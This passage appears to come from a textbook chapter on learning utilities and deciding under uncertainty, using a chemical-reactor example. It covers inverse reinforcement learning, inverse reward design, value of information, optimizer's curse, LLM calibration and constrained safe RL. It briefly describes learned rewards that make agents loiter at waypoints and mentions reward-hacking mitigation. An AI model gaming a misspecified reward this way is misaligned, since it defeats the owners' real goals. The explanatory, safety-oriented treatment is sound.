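The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The trips reflected how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

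Predicting more choices of the same kind is easier than identifying the reward function behind them, because many reward functions fit the same behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an extreme example. If every action always earns the same reward, all behavior is optimal, so this reward function fits whatever the person did. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data, for comparisons as well as demonstrations.

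Rawat and Rust write out one family of rewards that no record can tell apart. For any function *h* that gives each state a number,

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · h(s′) − h(s)

leads to the same behavior as r, where β is the discount and p gives the chance of reaching each next state. But this holds only while p stays the same. Suppose operators vent the vessel whenever the pressure is high. One reward function pays for low pressure at the next check, and another pays for the act of venting. Both fit the logs. If the vent then becomes blocked, an agent with the first reward looks for another way to lower the pressure, while an agent with the second keeps venting to no effect.

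To get a single set of rewards, researchers add assumptions, for example that they know the reward for one action in every state. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the fitted rewards can match past behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions when the environment changes.

### Fear of an explosion or belief in one

An operator's beliefs add another unknown. Suppose two operators both shut the reactor down when its temperature reaches 160 °C.

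| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of a runaway at 160 °C | 1% | 5% |
| Utility of a shutdown | 99 | 95 |
| Utility of continuing at 160 °C, by the operator's own beliefs | 99 | 95 |

Both operators reach the point of indifference at 160 °C, so their logs look the same, but Operator A fears an explosion more and Operator B thinks one is more likely. The difference shows up when engineers install a display with the true probability, which is 3% at that temperature. Continuing is then worth 97, so A still shuts down at 160 °C but B now carries on.

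A common solution is to assume that people's beliefs match the true frequencies, which economists call *rational expectations*. Here that would give a shutdown a utility of 97 for both operators, which is wrong for both. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) recommends asking people for their probabilities instead of assuming them. An interviewer could ask each operator how many of 1,000 readings of 160 °C would turn out to be runaways, and then infer the utilities from the answers and the logs.

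It also helps to observe the same person in several environments. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies people who gather evidence and decide when to stop, much as the operators do. Its method tests whether someone's decisions in different environments could all be optimal and, if so, returns all the costs that fit them. The method needs the true state and the final decision in each case, but not the readings the person saw.

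Observing a person in more environments doesn't help if their way of planning is also unknown. Someone who perfectly maximizes a utility function behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimizes its negative. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior alone can't determine how to split a policy into a goal and a method of planning. Preferring simple explanations still leaves some badly wrong answers possible. If an operator often reacts late on night shifts, the designer has to decide whether to count this as tiredness or as a preference for output, because the logs are consistent with both.

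### When a learned utility mistakes a step for the goal

People often choose something because of what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies what happens when a learned reward function assigns reward to such a means as if it were the goal.

Their model has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. If it tries to move on, it reaches a waypoint with a small probability ε at each step. The waypoint has a reward of −1, and the agent can stay there or go on to the goal. The goal has a large reward M, and from there the agent returns to the common state. The agent should maximize its average reward per step, which means always moving on.

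Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1%. The table shows each state's reward and its *value*, which is how much better off an agent following the best policy is in that state than in the common state.

| State | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Waypoint | −1 | 97.1 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 |

The best policy earns an average of 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward function is right except that it gives the waypoint 5 instead of −1. By this measure, an agent that keeps moving earns about 1.03 per step, because it spends so much time in the common state, while an agent that stays at the waypoint earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, any learned reward above 0.99 for the waypoint makes the agent stay there, although the goal is worth 100.

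Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result for this model, where the learned reward is a weighted mix of true reward and value. However small the weight on value, the agent ends up at the waypoint if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

They also show how such a mixture can arise from comparisons. Suppose people judge short pieces of behavior by the rewards so far plus the value of the final state, but the learning program models their judgments as depending only on the rewards. If people compare single steps, and the comparisons link all the states, the program learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward function, and more data doesn't help. In the three-state model with ε at 1%, the agent then gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.01. Comparing longer pieces gives a mixture of reward and value, which can still cause the failure.

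The result about single-step comparisons holds for any finite set of states and actions, but the proofs that the agent gets stuck cover only the three-state model. Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure wherever the agent can rarely return to high-reward states but can easily return to states that lead to them. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. The reactor meets both conditions, because a batch finishes only once every forty checks but the agent can cool the vessel at every check. If operators prefer cooling because it protects the batch, an agent that learns a reward for cooling could cool indefinitely and never finish the batch.

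A designer can reward progress by basing the reward on changes in a potential function, as in the vacuum-cleaner example, so that the agent gets no reward for staying at a waypoint. When collecting comparisons, the designer can show people complete batches so that they have less to anticipate.

### A written reward as evidence

Reward functions that people write by hand also leave things out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had considered. In their model, the probability that a designer who wants *w* writes the reward *w̃* is proportional to

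e^(β · w · φ̃),

where *w* is a list of weights on features of the environment and φ̃ is the average amount of each feature that the agent encounters when it follows *w̃* in the training environment. The product w · φ̃ is how well that behavior serves the designer's real aims, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent applies Bayes' rule to get a probability for each possible *w*.

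Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in *Lavaland*, a set of grid maps on which a robot must reach a target while preferring dirt to grass. The training maps had no lava, and the test maps were 5% lava. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behavior in training, so the robot treated the right weight as uncertain. It then planned for the worst weights in a sample of plausible ones, and avoided the lava in most runs. A robot that took the written reward literally entered the lava much more often. The method also reduced failures when the robot had no lava detector and received only a list of 50 numbers for each square. It did less well when the designer had defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could misclassify lava as the target.

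The cautious robot can miss good outcomes, because it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidate rewards. The researchers generated the written rewards themselves, so the experiment didn't test the kinds of mistakes real designers make.

Later work made the designer's part easier. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the program combines them as independent evidence about one true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to using the original method well, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed that approach. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) still uses the central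 idea. It treats the learned reward as imperfect and reduces it wherever both the model and the people are uncertain.

### One best guess or several candidates

A designer has to decide whether the finished agent should use one utility function or several, each with a probability. Suppose a high reading has made continuing too risky, and the reactor's agent has a new option of releasing gas into a storage tank. Two utility functions fit everything the owner has said and done. The first has a probability of 99.5%, and under it the release is harmless and saves the batch, so it has a utility of 100. Under the second, the release is as bad as an explosion. A shutdown has a utility of 99 under both, and asking the owner lowers utility by 0.1.

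| Approach | What the agent does | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Use the likelier function | Releases the gas | 99.5 |
| Average the two functions | Releases the gas | 99.5 |
| Plan for the worse function | Shuts down | 99 |
| Ask the owner first | Follows the answer | 99.9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that averages over possible utility functions makes the same choices as an agent with one fixed function, the average, so averaging is no better here than using the best guess. The uncertainty matters only if the agent can learn more before acting or has a rule that makes it cautious. It can also give the agent a reason to defer to people who try to stop it.

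The comparison works because both functions assign 0 to an explosion and 100 to a normal batch. Without a shared scale, averages and worst cases depend on arbitrary choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their cautious planner was sensitive to where they set each reward's zero, and that it performed best when they set the zero at the average behavior in training.

Keeping several candidate utility functions takes more computation than keeping one, and they are harder for an engineer to inspect. It also gives no protection against an error that all the candidates share. If every candidate was learned from comparisons in which people favored cooling as a step toward a finished batch, even the one that scores endless cooling lowest may still reward it. A single function is enough when all the plausible ones recommend the same actions. Otherwise, keeping several lets the agent recognize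 when it should ask.

### Reward functions written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write reward functions as code. In an early system, Eureka, GPT-4 wrote candidate rewards, the system trained an agent on each, and an evolutionary search improved the best ones. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) reports that this approach beat human-designed rewards on most of the complex tasks tried and taught a simulated hand to spin a pen. But the approach needed a lot of computation and access to the environment's source code.

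More recent systems search more efficiently. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges the candidates in a tree and uses the results so far to decide which branch to extend, though it must still train agents repeatedly. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between an "Explorer" that tries new ideas, a "Guardian" that makes cautious refinements, and an "Evolver" that combines the best rewards.

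These systems work well on tasks where a program can measure success, such as spinning a pen. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested language models on tasks where the hard part is trading off goals: setting pandemic lockdowns, giving insulin and controlling traffic. Each task had two hidden reward functions to recover. The researchers ranked 500 histories by the hidden reward and by the one the model wrote, then scored how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

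Gemini 3 had uneven results when asked to write the reward directly. For one of the hidden traffic rewards, which simply favored high average speed, a detailed description led to perfect agreement. For an insulin reward that put health risks first, agreement was only 0.21, even though the description came from a model that had read the hidden reward's code.

The researchers' own method, EARS, uses language models to choose what to measure and then learns the weights from comparisons. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, agree on a few measurable features and a likely range for each. The program then invents pairs of results that differ in at most two features and picks the pair whose ranking is most uncertain given the answers so far. With a language model making the comparisons from the same detailed description, agreement on the insulin reward rose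 from 0.21 to 0.84. On the other traffic reward, which also valued safe distances, it rose only from 0.17 to 0.20. EARS did better than direct writing in most cases, even though the language model had the same information both times, so comparing specific results seems easier for it than setting all the weights at once.

The comparisons came from the hidden rewards or from language models, and no people took part. Some of the invented results may be physically impossible, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge such results sensibly. For now, a designer can use a language model to suggest features and draft the code, but should get the most important trade-offs from people.

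### Choosing between asking and inferring

The best method depends on what the records contain and on how far the agent's future tasks will differ from them.

| Situation | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rare disasters, or a plant that nobody has run yet | Ask | The logs contain few relevant choices or none |
| Many routine choices by skilled people in a stable environment | Infer | The data are plentiful, and different fitted rewards predict similar behavior |
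| Good logs, but people may have misjudged the risks | Combine | Ask for their probabilities, then infer utilities from the logs |
| People can recognize good results but can't state the trade-offs | Combine | Fit weights to comparisons of complete results, including some lotteries |
| A written reward, and an agent that will meet new situations | Combine | Keep several candidate functions and ask when they disagree |

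Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, provide a way to combine the methods by treating observed behaviour as another form of preference elicitation. Their program starts with probabilities over possible preferences, which can come from an interview, and updates them from the observed behaviour. At the reactor, the designer would ask the owner about explosions, because the logs may not contain any, and use the operators' everyday choices to learn how they trade output against energy. If the logged choices then imply a much higher tolerance for explosions than the owner's 1%, the designer should ask the operators what they believe the risk is before changing the 99.

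## Choosing an action under uncertainty

Once the utilities are set, the agent can calculate which action to choose. Its options can include taking another reading before it acts. After a high reading at the reactor, checking a second sensor is better than shutting down at once if the shutdown can wait and the two sensors don't fail together.

### From a reading to a choice

Out of 100,000 checks, a runaway is under way at 100, and the sensor reads high at 95 of them. It also reads high at 2% of the 99,900 safe checks, or 1,998. A high reading therefore comes from a runaway in 95 of 2,093 cases, or 4.5%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

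P(runaway | high) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) = 0.045.

After a high reading, continuing has an expected utility of 0.955 × 100 = 95.5 and shutting down has 99, so the agent shuts down, even though about 21 of every 22 high readings are false alarms. After a normal reading, the chance of a runaway falls to 0.005%, so continuing has an expected utility of 99.995.

An agent that follows the sensor averages 99.97 per check, compared with 99.90 for an agent without one. The difference of 0.07 is the sensor's *value of information*, the gain in expected utility from making an observation before choosing.

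### The value of a second reading

Suppose the agent has seen a high reading and can check a second sensor of the same quality before it decides. The sensors are independent, meaning that in a given state, an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely.

| Second reading | Probability | Chance of a runaway | Best action | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.2% | 69.3% | Shut down | 99 |
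| Normal | 93.8% | 0.24% | Continue | 99.76 |

Looking again has an expected utility of 0.062 × 99 + 0.938 × 99.76 = 99.71, which is 0.71 more than shutting down at once. All of the gain comes from the normal reading, because after a high reading the agent shuts down, as it would have done anyway. Even a perfect test would add only 0.95 at this point, so the agent should never run a test if doing so would itself lose more utility than that.

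If the first sensor's reading is normal, a reading from the second has no value because the agent would continue whatever it showed. Even a high second reading would raise the chance of a runaway to only 0.24%, below the owner's limit of 1%.

A runaway may explode before the agent can act on the second reading. Let q be the chance of this. In a runaway, the second sensor reads high 95% of the time and the agent then shuts down, so looking again would be worth 0.95 × 99 = 94.05 if there were no delay. The delay therefore lowers the expected gain from looking by 0.0454 × 94.05 × q, or 4.27q. If q is 5%, the gain falls from 0.71 to 0.50. It reaches zero when q is 0.71/4.27, or about 17%, and above that the agent should shut down at once.

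The gain also depends on the sensors being independent. If both run off one faulty power supply and the second always repeats the first, a second high reading is certain. The chance of a runaway then stays at 4.5%, and the agent shuts down for a utility of 99, so the gain is zero. If the second sensor copies the first half the time and is otherwise independent, the gain is half of 0.71, or about 0.36.

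An agent that wrongly assumes the readings are independent would put the chance of a runaway at 69% after two high readings and would value a worthless second reading at 0.71. Before buying a second sensor, an engineer should check what it shares with the first, such as wiring, calibration or a sampling pipe. A pressure gauge may complement a thermometer better than another thermometer would.

### Planning a sequence of actions

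An action can also change which choices the agent has later. Richard Bellman's equation from the 1950s handles this by giving each state a value V, the highest expected total the agent can get from there on:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ].

The agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward r plus γ times the expected value of the next state, where γ is the discount factor. If the number of steps is fixed, a program computes these values by starting at the last step and working backward.

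Suppose the reactor's cooling pump is worn, which gives each batch a 0.5% chance of exploding. A repair deducts 1 point. A good pump prevents explosions but has a 10% chance of wearing out during each batch. A finished batch earns 100 points, and an explosion earns nothing and ends production. There is no discounting.

| Action with a worn pump | One batch left | Two batches left |
|---|---|---|
| Run the batch | 99.5 | 198.50 |
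| Repair the pump, then run | 99 | 198.95 |

For the last batch, running scores 0.995 × 100 = 99.5, which beats 100 − 1 = 99 for repairing. With two batches left, running scores 0.995 × (100 + 99.5) = 198.50 and repairing scores −1 + 100 + 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 99.5 = 198.95, so the agent should repair the pump, which it would never do if it looked only one batch ahead. Giving up a batch by shutting down is never best, since it scores 99 with one batch left and 198.5 with two.

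This calculation is manageable when the agent can see the state, because each step back in time needs one pass over the states and actions. For a plant that runs indefinitely, a program can repeat the passes until the values converge, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded.

### Planning when the state is hidden

If the agent can't see the state, it can apply the same equation to its belief b:

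V(b) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ · Σₑ P(e | b, a) · V(bₐₑ) ].

The sum now runs over the possible readings e, and bₐₑ is the updated belief after action a and reading e. The second-sensor calculation was one example. More generally, let p be the current probability of a runaway, and suppose one more free, immediate reading is available.

| Plan | Expected utility | Range of p where it is best |
|---|---|---|
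| Continue | 100 − 100p | Below 0.02% |
| Read the sensor and follow it | 99.98 − 5.93p | 0.02% to 16.5% |
| Shut down | 99 | Above 16.5% |

On a graph of value against belief, each plan is a straight line, and V(b) is the height of the highest line at belief b. An exact algorithm stores every line that is highest somewhere. The number of candidate plans grows quickly with length, because a longer plan consists of an action and a follow-up plan for each possible reading. With two actions and two readings, 100 existing plans produce 2 × 100² = 20,000 candidates one step longer. No algorithm can solve every problem of this kind exactly over an unlimited number of steps.

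Practical planners approximate in different ways. *Point-based* methods compute values only at a sample of beliefs that the agent is likely to reach, and some have handled problems with millions of states. *Monte Carlo tree search* simulates possible futures from the current belief and spends most of its time on the promising actions. A simpler program treats the last few readings as if they were the state. A planner can also assume that the state will become visible after the next action. This is fast, but it gives the agent no reason to take a reading, so it is a poor choice for the reactor.

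### Paying for a better sensor

A sensor may be wrong because someone is falsifying its readings. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) studies a controller that must work out which of its sensors it can trust. It first analyzes a simple model in which the hidden state is whether a sensor is under attack. The agent runs either a check that uses few resources or one that uses more, then declares whether the sensor is under attack.

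Let π be the agent's probability of an attack, τ the chance that a check detects one, and α the chance of a false alarm. The expected error after the check is

L(π) = min[πτ, (1 − π)α] + min[π(1 − τ), (1 − π)(1 − α)].

The two terms cover the cases of an alarm and no alarm. In each case the agent declares the more likely state, so its probability of being wrong is the smaller of the two probabilities. The expensive check is worth running when it reduces L by more than its immediate cost. Suppose the cheap check has a 70% detection rate and a 20% false alarm rate, while the expensive one matches the reactor's sensor, with rates of 95% and 2%.

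| Probability of an attack | Error after cheap check | Error after expensive check | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.035 | 0.215 |
| 95% | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.002 |

If using the expensive check is as bad as making 0.1 errors, the agent should use it when π is between about 12% and 85%. Andersson and Dán prove that the values of π at which the check is worth using always form a single interval, unless it is never worth using. This rule counts only the immediate benefit. They also prove that whenever the agent should use the check under this rule, it should also do so under the best long-term policy, as long as the choice of check doesn't affect the attacks. Under that policy, the agent may also use the check in other cases, because what it learns now helps it later.

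The full system balances a pole on a simulated cart, using a wheel encoder, a camera and a motion sensor. To check a suspect sensor, it pushes the cart in a way that makes the predictions with and without that sensor differ as much as possible. Because the push disturbs the cart, the system tries it only when its belief is between 50% and 59%, a range chosen by tuning against simulated attacks.

In 50 simulated runs of each attack, Andersson and Dán found that their method dropped the pole much less often than five alternatives, all of which failed every time in the longer attacks. A version that never pushed the cart also beat the alternatives but did worse than the full system, especially when the attacker targeted several sensors. For example, this version took longer to trust the encoder again after an attack on it ended.

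The method assumes that attacks on different sensors are independent, on the grounds that a powerful attacker could target any of them. But an attacker who reaches one sensor through a plant's network can often reach the others too. The agent then gives too much weight to agreement between sensors, just as it does when they share a power supply.

### How the utility curve expresses attitude to risk

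The shape of the utility curve already accounts for risk, so an agent that averages utilities needs no separate allowance for it. On the owner's output curve, 2 tonnes has a utility of 0, 5 tonnes has 0.5 and 10 tonnes has 1, so the curve rises more steeply at first.

Suppose a steady recipe always yields 5.5 tonnes and an erratic one yields 2 or 10 with equal probability. An agent that averages tonnes picks the erratic recipe, which averages 6. If the utility curve is straight between 5 and 10 tonnes, the steady recipe has a utility of 0.55 and the erratic one averages 0.5, so an agent that averages utilities picks the steady recipe. A curve that flattens out like this makes the agent *risk-averse*. A straight line makes it indifferent to risk, and a curve that gets steeper makes it seek risk.

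A designer who also subtracts a penalty for variability counts the owner's caution twice. Applying the curve to the wrong quantity can also overstate that caution. Over 100 batches, the erratic recipe produces an average total of 600 tonnes, compared with 550 for the steady recipe, and it produces more about 90% of the time. If the owner cares about the year's total, the designer should apply the curve to that total. An explosion that ends production can't be averaged out over later batches, and designers often limit its probability separately.

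The usual measure of risk aversion, named after Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, is −u″(w)/u′(w), the curvature at wealth w divided by the slope. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, estimated it for language models that could accept or decline programming contracts. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1. For each level of winnings w, they found the stated probability of success p above which a model tended to accept. At that probability the model should be indifferent, so

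p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w).

If a model with no winnings switches at 70%, for example, setting u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1 gives u(−1) = −0.7/0.3, or about −2.33. Losing a dollar then counts for more than twice as much as gaining one. Every model tested came out risk-averse. But the calculation assumes that each model acts on the probability it states. If a model acts on lower odds than it states, it will look more risk-averse than it is.

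### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate is overrated on average, even if the estimate for each option is unbiased. This happens because an option is more likely to rank first when its value has been overestimated.

Suppose three options are all truly worth 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an agent that chooses that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. With thirty options the figure is about 2, according to a passage from Russell and Norvig quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

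The bias shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, they originally reported an average disappointment of 0.22. In 2007 they corrected this to 0.54 because of an error in their simulation. The agent picks the best option 73% of the time in that case. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is 0.07 and the agent picks the best option 98% of the time.

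The optimizer's curse can make an agent take risks it should refuse. Suppose shutting down the reactor is worth 99, each of its thirty possible settings is truly worth 97, and the agent's estimates of the settings have a standard error of 1. About half the time, at least one setting will appear to be worth more than 99, and the agent will run it instead of shutting down. It then loses 2 points on average, and giving it more settings to search makes the mistake more likely.

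The remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent knew beforehand. If true values have a mean of m and a variance of t² across options, and an estimate x has an error variance of s², both following bell curves, the corrected value is

m + t²/(t² + s²) · (x − m).

The noisier the estimate, the closer the correction brings it to m. Suppose settings average 99.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

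| Setting | Estimate | Standard error | Weight on estimate | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 99.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 99.32 |
| Familiar | 99.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 99.52 |

The agent should choose the familiar setting, even though the new one had the higher estimate. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a similar example with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled as holding 50 coins. Nine others hold 45 coins each but have very noisy labels, the highest of which is 60. Someone who trusts the labels picks the box marked 60 and gets 5 fewer coins than the accurately labeled box holds.

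Other commenters point out that if every estimate is equally noisy and the options share the same m and t, the correction lowers expectations without changing which option comes first, and that it depends on choosing m and t sensibly. A *hierarchical* model can estimate them from the whole set of options. Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did an overlapping paper a year later, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of the later paper. Another commenter suggests testing the leading option hardest before choosing it, which in the reactor means taking the next measurement at the setting that looks best.

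### When a language model supplies the probabilities

Some recent agents get their probabilities by asking a language model, but these estimates are often too optimistic when they concern the model's own work. In the contract experiment, half the tasks were beyond each model, yet every model's average stated chance of success stayed above 50%, even after a series of failures. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were close to rational given those estimates. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more with experience, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts rather than because they got better at predicting which tasks they could do.

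A designer can use past results to correct an agent's systematic overconfidence. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, how likely it was to answer factual questions correctly, then fitted a curve from its stated confidence to its actual success rate. This cut the average gap between confidence and success rate from 0.618 to 0.029. The method needs many recorded outcomes, which rare disasters don't provide. A thousand reactor checks contain about one runaway, so the sensor's tested error rates are a better basis for estimating the risk.

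Ding and colleagues then tested whether the model could use probabilities to decide when to look for more information. One of three boxes held a prize, and each box the model opened to check reduced the prize's value. The model followed the best policy in 23% of cases when it didn't know the probabilities and in 94% when it did. Much of that gain was inevitable, since nobody can find the best policy without the probabilities. But the model also needed step-by-step reasoning. With that turned off, it followed the best policy in only 20% of cases, even when it knew the probabilities.

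The gains were smaller in more realistic tasks. When the model had to read data files in unknown formats, ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that always ran a test before trying its code, whatever the test cost. Training with explicit probabilities produced an agent that adapted to the costs, but its average reward was only slightly higher (0.268 compared with 0.259).

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models without reasoning can't accurately update probabilities on new evidence, even in a simple setting where a formula gives the exact answer. The probabilities they gave in separate conversations often broke basic rules, such as the requirement to add up to 1, though stronger models were mostly consistent within one conversation. Where the error rates are known, as with the reactor's sensor, ordinary code should apply Bayes' rule.

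Small models also have trouble acting on the probabilities they state. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six models with up to 12 billion parameters to estimate probabilities in cases from 20 datasets, such as the probability that a student would drop out. The models first saw only the evidence, then the same evidence with a description of how bad each kind of mistake would be. When asked for an immediate answer, they contradicted their stated probability in a quarter to a half of decisions. Adding the description also shifted their probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain, even though how bad a mistake would be is not evidence about whether the student will drop out.

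Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on their own original probabilities, paired with the actions those implied. This reduced the shift to between 0.02 and 0.12 for models that answered directly. Three of the larger models, trained to write out the calculation, misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of decisions when the format was familiar, but made more mistakes when it was unfamiliar, such as a bet instead of an insurance premium. The training made the models consistent but not necessarily accurate. A model that puts the chance of a runaway at 0.5% after a high reading, and therefore lets the reactor continue, loses 3.5 points of expected utility.

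The researchers also removed one or both costs from some cases, so that no action was justified. When untrained models answered directly, they identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11% to 43% of cases. The best system used one trained model to check whether the information was complete and another to decide. It gave the right result in 88% to 99% of cases for five of the six models.

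The strongest models need less help. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about the same case, including direct requests for a probability, bets and decisions with stated costs, and tested whether a single underlying belief could explain all the answers. In the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other answers. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the choice was worded as a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest ones. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) found that capable models changed their advice on emergency patients when told how bad a missed emergency was compared with unnecessary care.

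A designer can therefore ask a strong model for a probability without mentioning the costs, correct it using past outcomes if there are enough of them, and let ordinary code choose the action. But one answer may not be enough. When Smolin and Wilder had two mid-range models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model followed. Averaging several independent runs reduces that variation but can't remove an error that all the runs share.

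## Stopping the agent from trading safety away

An agent can have accurate probabilities, calculate expected utility correctly and still run a reactor until it explodes. If output and safety are measured on a single utility scale, any gain in output is worth some added risk, and an agent running a plant has many chances to make that trade. Designers can change the utilities, limit the risk separately or restrict how hard the agent optimizes.

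### A trade the scale permits

Suppose the agent can run the reactor hotter. A hot batch is worth 100.5 instead of 100, but the chance of an explosion rises by 0.1 percentage points. Ignoring any risk at the normal setting, running hot has an expected utility of 0.999 × 100.5 = 100.4, so the agent runs hot. The owner's answers support this, since someone who accepts a 1% risk to gain 1 point should accept a 0.5% risk to gain half a point. But over 1,000 hot batches, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

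One reply is that the calculation leaves out most of the loss, because an explosion also loses all later batches. If each batch is worth 100, as in the worn-pump example, running hot gains 0.5 but carries a 0.1% chance of losing all remaining production. The expected loss equals the gain when five batches remain, counting the current one. An agent that plans ahead therefore uses the normal setting for the first 996 of 1,000 batches and runs only the last four hot, which cuts the total risk of an explosion to 0.4%.

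A designer should make this correction first, but it works only if the loss lasts. If the owner can replace the vessel before the next batch, or if the agent's discount factor is below 0.8 per batch, the agent will again prefer to run hot. The correction also depends on how much a lost batch is worth. The owner treated losing one batch in a shutdown as a loss of only 1 point, and at that value an explosion would have to prevent about 400 later batches to outweigh the gain.

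### Raising the penalty

Suppose from here on that the owner can replace the vessel between batches, so each batch is a separate decision. The simplest remedy is to give an explosion a negative utility. The agent stops running hot once that utility is below about −400.

Scoring an explosion at −400 also makes the agent abandon a batch at a 0.2% risk instead of the owner's 1%. The agent still trades safety for output, but it accepts less risk for the same gain. If engineers find a setting that adds the same half point for a 0.05% risk, the agent will use it, and the chance of an explosion over 1,000 batches will be 39%.

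The penalty also has to be larger when harm is delayed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) makes the agent lose C points at every step after an accident, and shows that a large enough C makes the best policy take only safe actions. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.9, a C above about 1.9 guarantees that the total discounted reward is negative if an accident happens within 10 steps. If the accident may take up to 40 steps, C has to exceed about 67.

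### Limits on risk and the prices they imply

The owner can limit the risk of an explosion directly. A limit of 1% over 1,000 batches, shared evenly, allows each batch a risk of about 1 in 100,000, which is a hundredth of what running hot adds. Nobody can confirm such a small risk by watching the plant, because 95% confidence would require about 300,000 batches without an explosion. How well the limit works therefore depends on how accurately the agent models the causes of explosions.

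A *constrained decision process* builds limits like this into planning. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, defines it as a decision problem with several reward functions, one to maximize and the others to restrict what policies may do. A program can solve it by subtracting λ points from the main reward for each unit of the restricted quantity. The program raises λ while the policy breaks the limit and lowers it while the policy stays under the limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) interprets λ as the "price" of violating the constraint.

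If the owner allows an average of 0.01 explosions per 1,000 batches, the agent does best by running ten batches hot. That limit implies a penalty of about 400 points per explosion, on top of the 100 already on the scale. An owner who accepts that penalty should abandon a batch when the risk of explosion reaches 0.2%, but this owner said 1%. Either the limit is stricter than the owner really wants or the 99 is wrong, and the designer should ask the owner which.

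With a slightly lower penalty the agent would run every batch hot, and with a slightly higher one it would run none hot. No fixed penalty produces exactly ten hot batches, so the agent has to count them or choose them at random. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, reports a similar failure. None of the penalties tested, which spanned six orders of magnitude, hit the 70% target.

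An agent with a risk limit has a reason to take as much risk as the limit allows. It runs the ten hot batches even though they add only 4 points to a total of 100,000. The best policy can also depend on where the agent starts. *Safe Dynamic Programming* (2021) deals with this by applying the limit from every state, with a separate multiplier for each. Its result holds only if some policy meets the limit from every state. Once a runaway has begun, there may be no such policy, in which case the agent needs another rule, such as minimizing the risk.

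### Scoring the worst cases

*Conditional value at risk* is the average result in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Explosions make up a tenth of the worst 1% of hot batches, so the average there is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 100.5 = 90.45. A normal batch scores 100, so an agent that maximizes this measure doesn't run hot.

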